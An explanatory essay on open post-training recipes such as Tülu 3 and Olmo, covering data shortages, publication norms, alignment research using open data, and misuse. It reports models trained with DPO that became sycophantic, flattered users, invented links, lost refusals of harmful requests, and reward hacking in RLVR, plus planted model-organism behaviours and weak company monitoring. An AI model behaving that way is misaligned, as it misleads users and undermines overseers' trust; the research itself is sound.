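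Much of the increase comes from longer tasks. Tülu 3's RLVR stage cut answers off at 2,048 tokens. In his talk, Lambert gave figures from a day of reinforcement learning at Microsoft, which he doesn't place at the frontier. The median attempt took 7 minutes for a maths or science problem, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for a software engineering task. Lambert guessed that attempts this long use millions of tokens. He compared open post-training to pretraining at the beginning of 2023, when few groups could afford it. He thinks the problem is solvable, but only with a lot of funding.

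Open post-training is short of public data as well as computing power. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, pointed out that pretraining relied on a huge public stock of documents that people had built for other reasons, such as Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl. Reinforcement learning needs tasks, and no comparable stock of those exists. Hall works at Open Athena, which helps build the open Marin models, so he has met this problem in practice.

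A task in Hall's sense, often called an RL environment, has four parts: a world, an intent, tools and a grader. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, the world is the code before the fix, along with the other software it needs to run. The intent is the bug report, the tools are the ones a programmer would use, and the grader is a set of tests that pass only if the fix works. Software developers routinely save all four, unlike people in most other professions.

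Even in software, very little of the saved material is usable. SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, drew on more than 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had a clear purpose and a test, and about 80% of those could not be made to run. That left 2,294 tasks, or roughly one in forty. OpenAI later paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of them, who flagged more than two-thirds as flawed. OpenAI kept 500 tasks, and a later audit found that about a sixth of these were broken too.

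One way around the shortage is to generate tasks from documents. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December 2026, describes a small, 4-billion-parameter research agent that learned to search the web without using the live web. Ai2's software takes a collection of documents and a few starting facts, then writes questions and grading criteria and sets up a local search engine. In Ai2's experiments, search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time each attempt spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. The agent beat the strongest earlier open agent by an average of 9.7 points across ten tests that involved searching the real web.

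The savings apply to search fees, not to the computers that train the model. Search is also easier to simulate realistically than a hospital ward or a contract negotiation, because saved pages can stand in for the web. Still, Ai2 released the environments along with the model, data and code, which adds a little to the public stock of tasks that Hall found missing.

The cost objection applies mainly to matching the leading companies. A group can publish a complete recipe for a small model quite cheaply, and researchers can learn a lot from it. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, designed for studying how abilities develop during training. But researchers can't easily tell which findings from small models will carry over to much larger models and longer tasks, and outsiders can't check this without equally open large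 models.

### Whether a norm exists

Several groups have published recipes at least as complete as Tülu 3's. Ai2's own Olmo 3, released in November 2025, went further by making its pretraining data public too. But Ai2 found it hard to keep up. Olmo 3 came out months later than planned, and Lambert admitted that Ai2 had been too slow to react to reasoning models, even though Tülu 3 had used similar methods.

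More recent open recipes concentrate on agents. They include OpenThoughts-Agent, from the group behind the OpenThoughts reasoning data, and TMax (2026), another project Lambert worked on. Marin has released Snowball, which is about nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size. Nvidia follows the practice in part, publishing a good amount of the data for its Nemotron models but not all of it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, used Nemotron as his main example of this middle ground.

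By contrast, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined in August came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had no obvious reason to make the results look bad. The same report does praise a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model with its weights, data and training code. Still, the count suggests that a developer can have a very successful "open" model without publishing how it was made. Eight of the ten most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, had open weights.

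Full publication can therefore hardly be called a norm. Companies adopted the kind of reinforcement learning that Tülu 3 named, but most did not adopt its approach to publishing. Those who did are mainly non-profits, academics and public bodies, and there are fewer of them than the number of projects suggests, because Olmo 3 and DR Tulu 2 both come from Ai2 and Lambert worked on several of the projects. In his farewell post, he wrote that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and losing ground. He was about to raise that problem with funders, but Snowball's lag and Mozilla's count are both consistent with his assessment.

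## Alignment research with open recipes, and the risk of misuse

A full recipe lets researchers do three things that they cannot do with a model's weights alone. They can compare checkpoints from before and after each training stage to find out when a behaviour appeared. They can search the training data for the examples most likely to have caused it (data attribution). They can change one thing in the recipe, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Researchers have mostly done this work with Ai2's Olmo models, whose post-training grew out of Tülu 3's.

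### How much Olmo's preference data owes to Tülu 3

Olmo 2's post-training follows the Tülu 3 recipe, with adjusted settings and more permissively licensed data, according to Ai2's paper *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Ai2 also built the preference pairs in nearly the same way. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how early versions of Olmo 2 and 20 outside models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o rated them on the same four qualities as for Tülu 3.

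Olmo 3's preference data, called Dolci, draws less directly on Tülu 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 260,000 prompts, about a tenth of them from Tülu 3's persona sets for maths and coding. Another 10,000 are conversations that Ai2 built from Tülu 3's preference prompts. The answers are new, and about half of the pairs use a method called delta learning. A large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected answer, so nobody has to pay for a judge to rate them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed the method as a simplification of Tülu 3's recipe, in which GPT-4o's ratings cost about $10,000.

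### Tracing harmful answers to training pairs

Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting models, has published two studies of this data. In the first, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri looked at a type of harmful request that Olmo 2 7B refused after SFT but often answered after DPO. To find the cause, they used the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text:

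v = average over test prompts of [ a(DPO model's answer) − a(SFT model's answer) ]

d = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer)

Here a(·) is the SFT model's average activation over an answer, and the vector v represents the change in behaviour. If a training pair's d points in nearly the same direction as v, the pair probably encouraged the change. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

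Xiao and Aranguri then altered the data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and measured harmful answers to 120 new requests.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out data from four of the 20 outside models | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the total, did not worsen results on tests of maths, instruction following and unnecessary refusals. Swapping the answers slightly lowered the maths score. Ranking all the data cost about $30, compared with $500 for having a language model read it.

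These results also support the suspicion that Tülu 3's safety score fell during DPO because GPT-4o did not rate answers on harmlessness. The experiment used Olmo 2's data, but GPT-4o rated Tülu 3's data on the same criteria.

The retraining is much better evidence than the ranking alone, because a ranking always puts something at the top, whether or not it caused the behaviour. *Where do LLM values come from* used the same method on a case in which Olmo 3 had learned to validate a user's delusions. The highest-ranked pair favoured compliance and the lowest-ranked pair favoured refusal, but the ranking could not show why one had outweighed the other.

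### Predicting problems before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Goodfire's second study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such problems in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features. Some of these features match recognisable concepts, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture. They ran Dolci's answers through a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had completed SFT and noted which groups of features were more common in the preferred answers. DPO should then make the matching concepts more common in the model's own answers.

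The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed (R² = 0.9), or 58% for predictions about particular kinds of prompt. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the method works on unfamiliar prompts.

The method flagged preference pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Standard safety tests confirmed that DPO weakened refusals of harmful requests in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so part of the change was a welcome drop in overcaution. Goodfire's summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, says the 70B model was trained on Tülu 3's data, while the paper describes all four as trained on Dolci. If the summary is right, Tülu 3's pairs had the same effect.

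The team also found behaviours that few people would have thought to test for. After DPO, the Llama model flattered users who sent it pseudo-profound physics questions, made up web links on sensitive subjects, and more often identified which benchmark a question came from. It was also more likely to write unsavoury fan fiction, including stories in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas.

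Bhalla and colleagues compared several remedies. One was reward shaping, which replaces the reward r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x with

r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

where s measures how strongly the answer shows an unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. A version of this was the only remedy that fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without also restoring refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability. The remedies did less for the narrower behaviours, and of the four listed above, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Filtering the preference data did not get rid of the fan fiction, possibly because the SFT data contained even more of it.

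Ai2 (2026) presented the study as a demonstration of what its releases make possible, and Goodfire is building the method into a product. Both therefore have reason to emphasise the successes, although the paper reports the failures openly.

### A fault spread across the whole dataset

The most informative experiment on this data concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They then replied with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and RLVR left the rate about the same.

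The training data had no conversations in which an assistant gives way to the user, which were the obvious place to look. Only 4% of the preference data had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. Preferred answers were also no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user.

Blank and colleagues suspected the models that had written the answers. If model C writes all the preferred answers and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the data is

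log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer y. Anything C does more often than R therefore earns a reward, which could include habits that never appear in the training examples. Qwen3-32B gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

To test the idea, the team trained 15 new versions of Olmo 3 7B on the same prompts, with answers from different pairs of models. The log of the ratio between the rates at which the two models in each pair gave way accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The version trained on answers from the original pair of Qwen models gave way 35% of the time. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

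Tülu 3 provided a second check. Its DPO stage, which used answers from many models, slightly reduced the behaviour. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, DPO more than doubled the behaviour. The cheaper version of the recipe thus seems to have introduced the fault.

Removing 60,000 pairs selected by Xiao and Aranguri's attribution method, twice as many as in the Olmo 2 experiment, did not reduce sycophancy here. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Developers can apparently filter out some unwanted behaviours, but to prevent others they have to change how they make the data.

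Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO on Dolci barely changed general sycophancy. They used different tests and a Llama model that already scored high after SFT, so the two results may not conflict. Still, they don't show that Dolci makes every model more sycophantic in every way.

### Finding the stage at which behaviour changed

Comparing checkpoints is the cheapest method because it requires no training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often 12 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B gave unsafe answers on two tests. These percentages cover the Instruct version, which answers directly, and the Think version, which reasons first:

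| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the rate in both versions, as it had with Tülu 3, and with Olmo 2 on the requests Xiao and Aranguri studied. The comparison doesn't explain the increase because the stages differ in both data and training methods.

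*Where do LLM values come from* tracked 265 values through the same model's training, using 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. The model's ranking of values changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. It suggested that this was because Olmo's reinforcement learning used only verifiable rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, since Ai2 also had a language model score the answers to general chat prompts.

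### Capabilities, character and reward hacking

Researchers can also trace abilities to data. In work described in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected a model's answers. They sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training corpus and compared their influence on four benchmarks. Answers about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random ones. The study needed open pretraining data, which Tülu 3 lacks.

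Other projects use Ai2's recipe to run experiments. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later alignment, and used Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages for post-training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies test models in which researchers deliberately plant a behaviour to see whether interpretability tools can find it. With the full recipe, the team could plant behaviours during Olmo's original DPO stage as well as in a finished model. How well the tools worked depended strongly on how the team had trained the model to show the behaviour, so a tool that works on one test model may fail on a behaviour that arose naturally.

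Character training shapes a model's personality, such as how warm, blunt or curious it seems. Companies do it but publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, including Lambert, released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). For each of 11 personas, they wrote about ten first-person statements describing the character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, followed the statements to write the preferred answers for DPO, while the model in training wrote the rejected answers without them. The trained model then produced 12,000 self-descriptions and conversations with itself for SFT.

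To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, had another model guess which it had picked, and ranked each model's traits from these guesses. Before training, the rankings for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B had an average correlation of 0.44. Training on the same character description raised it to 0.87. Scores on common benchmarks hardly changed.

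This project needed only open weights to start from, but its own code, data and checkpoints are public, which could help with checking for side effects. For example, its DPO stage contrasts a larger model's answers with a smaller one's, much like delta learning, so it might pass on traits that nobody wrote into the character description.

Trillium Labs, Lambert's new non-profit, plans to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. The nearly empty five-paragraph answer from Tülu 3's RLVR experiments was a mild example. To investigate such cases properly, researchers need the tasks, the code that checks the model's answers, and checkpoints saved during training.

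### What Olmo can reveal about frontier models

Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and noted that few developers release the checkpoints and data such work requires. Results on reinforcement learning are even less likely to carry over to leading companies' models. Olmo 3's largest reasoning model used 28 machines for reinforcement learning, and trained mostly on single answers to maths, coding and chat prompts, not the long agent tasks that those companies now use. The finding that reinforcement learning hardly changed Olmo's values is therefore weak evidence about models that have had far more of it.

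Leading recipes have also largely dropped DPO. Blank and colleagues found similar effects with six related methods, but all six learn from preferred and rejected answers. It would be useful to know whether distillation from specialist models also passes on unwanted traits.

Even a complete understanding of Olmo would not show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are safe. To judge that, outsiders would need the company's own evidence. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An open recipe for another model could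 not have revealed this. However, researchers cannot check METR's judgement without seeing the withheld examples, whereas anyone with enough computing power can repeat the Olmo experiments.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much they are missing. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) asked Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, what the companies might know about AI speeding up its own development. Denain doubted that the companies had some specific, much more alarming piece of evidence, but he thought their teams might be tracking figures that outsiders never see, such as efficiency gains in pretraining.

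### The misuse objection

People can also use an open recipe to train a capable assistant but leave out the safety data, which a model doesn't need for its other skills.

The usual reply to concerns about misuse is that anyone who has a model's weights can already retrain it. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025), a researcher at MIT, reported about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that their makers had deliberately trained to lack safeguards. Casper also said that people who generate child sexual abuse images favour open models because these models run offline with little moderation. This is serious evidence of harm from open weights, but it also suggests that misuse doesn't require a published recipe, since most popular open models come without one.

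Tülu 3 itself probably adds very little risk. Its models are two years old, and someone with bad intentions can download far stronger ones. The programmer Simon Willison said on *Oxide and Friends* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, can compete with the leading closed models.

Other recipes could add more risk. An organisation with a strong base model but little experience of post-training would learn more from a recipe than a hobbyist who downloads a finished assistant. Recipes for agents may include tasks and graders, some of which could help train dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems. Maiya and colleagues' release includes a persona designed to give harmful advice, which is useful for research but could also be a starting point for misuse. To test the added risk directly, researchers could give two groups the same weights, give only one the recipe, and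 compare what they could do.

Open data can also help defend against misuse. According to Casper, carefully selecting training data makes a model about ten times more resistant to tampering, but even then it withstands a couple of hundred steps of hostile training at most. Outside researchers can improve on this only if they have training data to experiment with.

The American debate in 2026 was largely about weights. Critics of open models pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to a summary in 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert replied that they were wrong to treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed, and wrong to assume that someone who downloads the weights can match a model's real-world performance without the necessary computing power and tools. In the summer, according to Willison, almost every big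 name in AI signed public letters on open weights and American leadership.

Lambert's second point is reasonable, but it makes the case for open recipes a little harder to make. If weights alone are not enough to make a model dangerous, the missing know-how and tools matter, and a recipe for training agents may provide some of them. It doesn't provide computing power, which is probably the bigger obstacle for most people.

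In his October lecture at Harvard, Lambert asked whether open technology platforms are controllable. Some developers try to control use through licences. Several open-weight models come with acceptable-use policies, and GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for the largest companies. Lambert noted that courts have not tested many of these terms, and they are unlikely to deter a criminal. Developers also cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

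The more practical control is to decide before release which parts to publish. The Olmo experiments relied mainly on preference data, checkpoints and training code for general assistants. A developer could release all of those and still hold back tasks that teach a model to attack computer systems.
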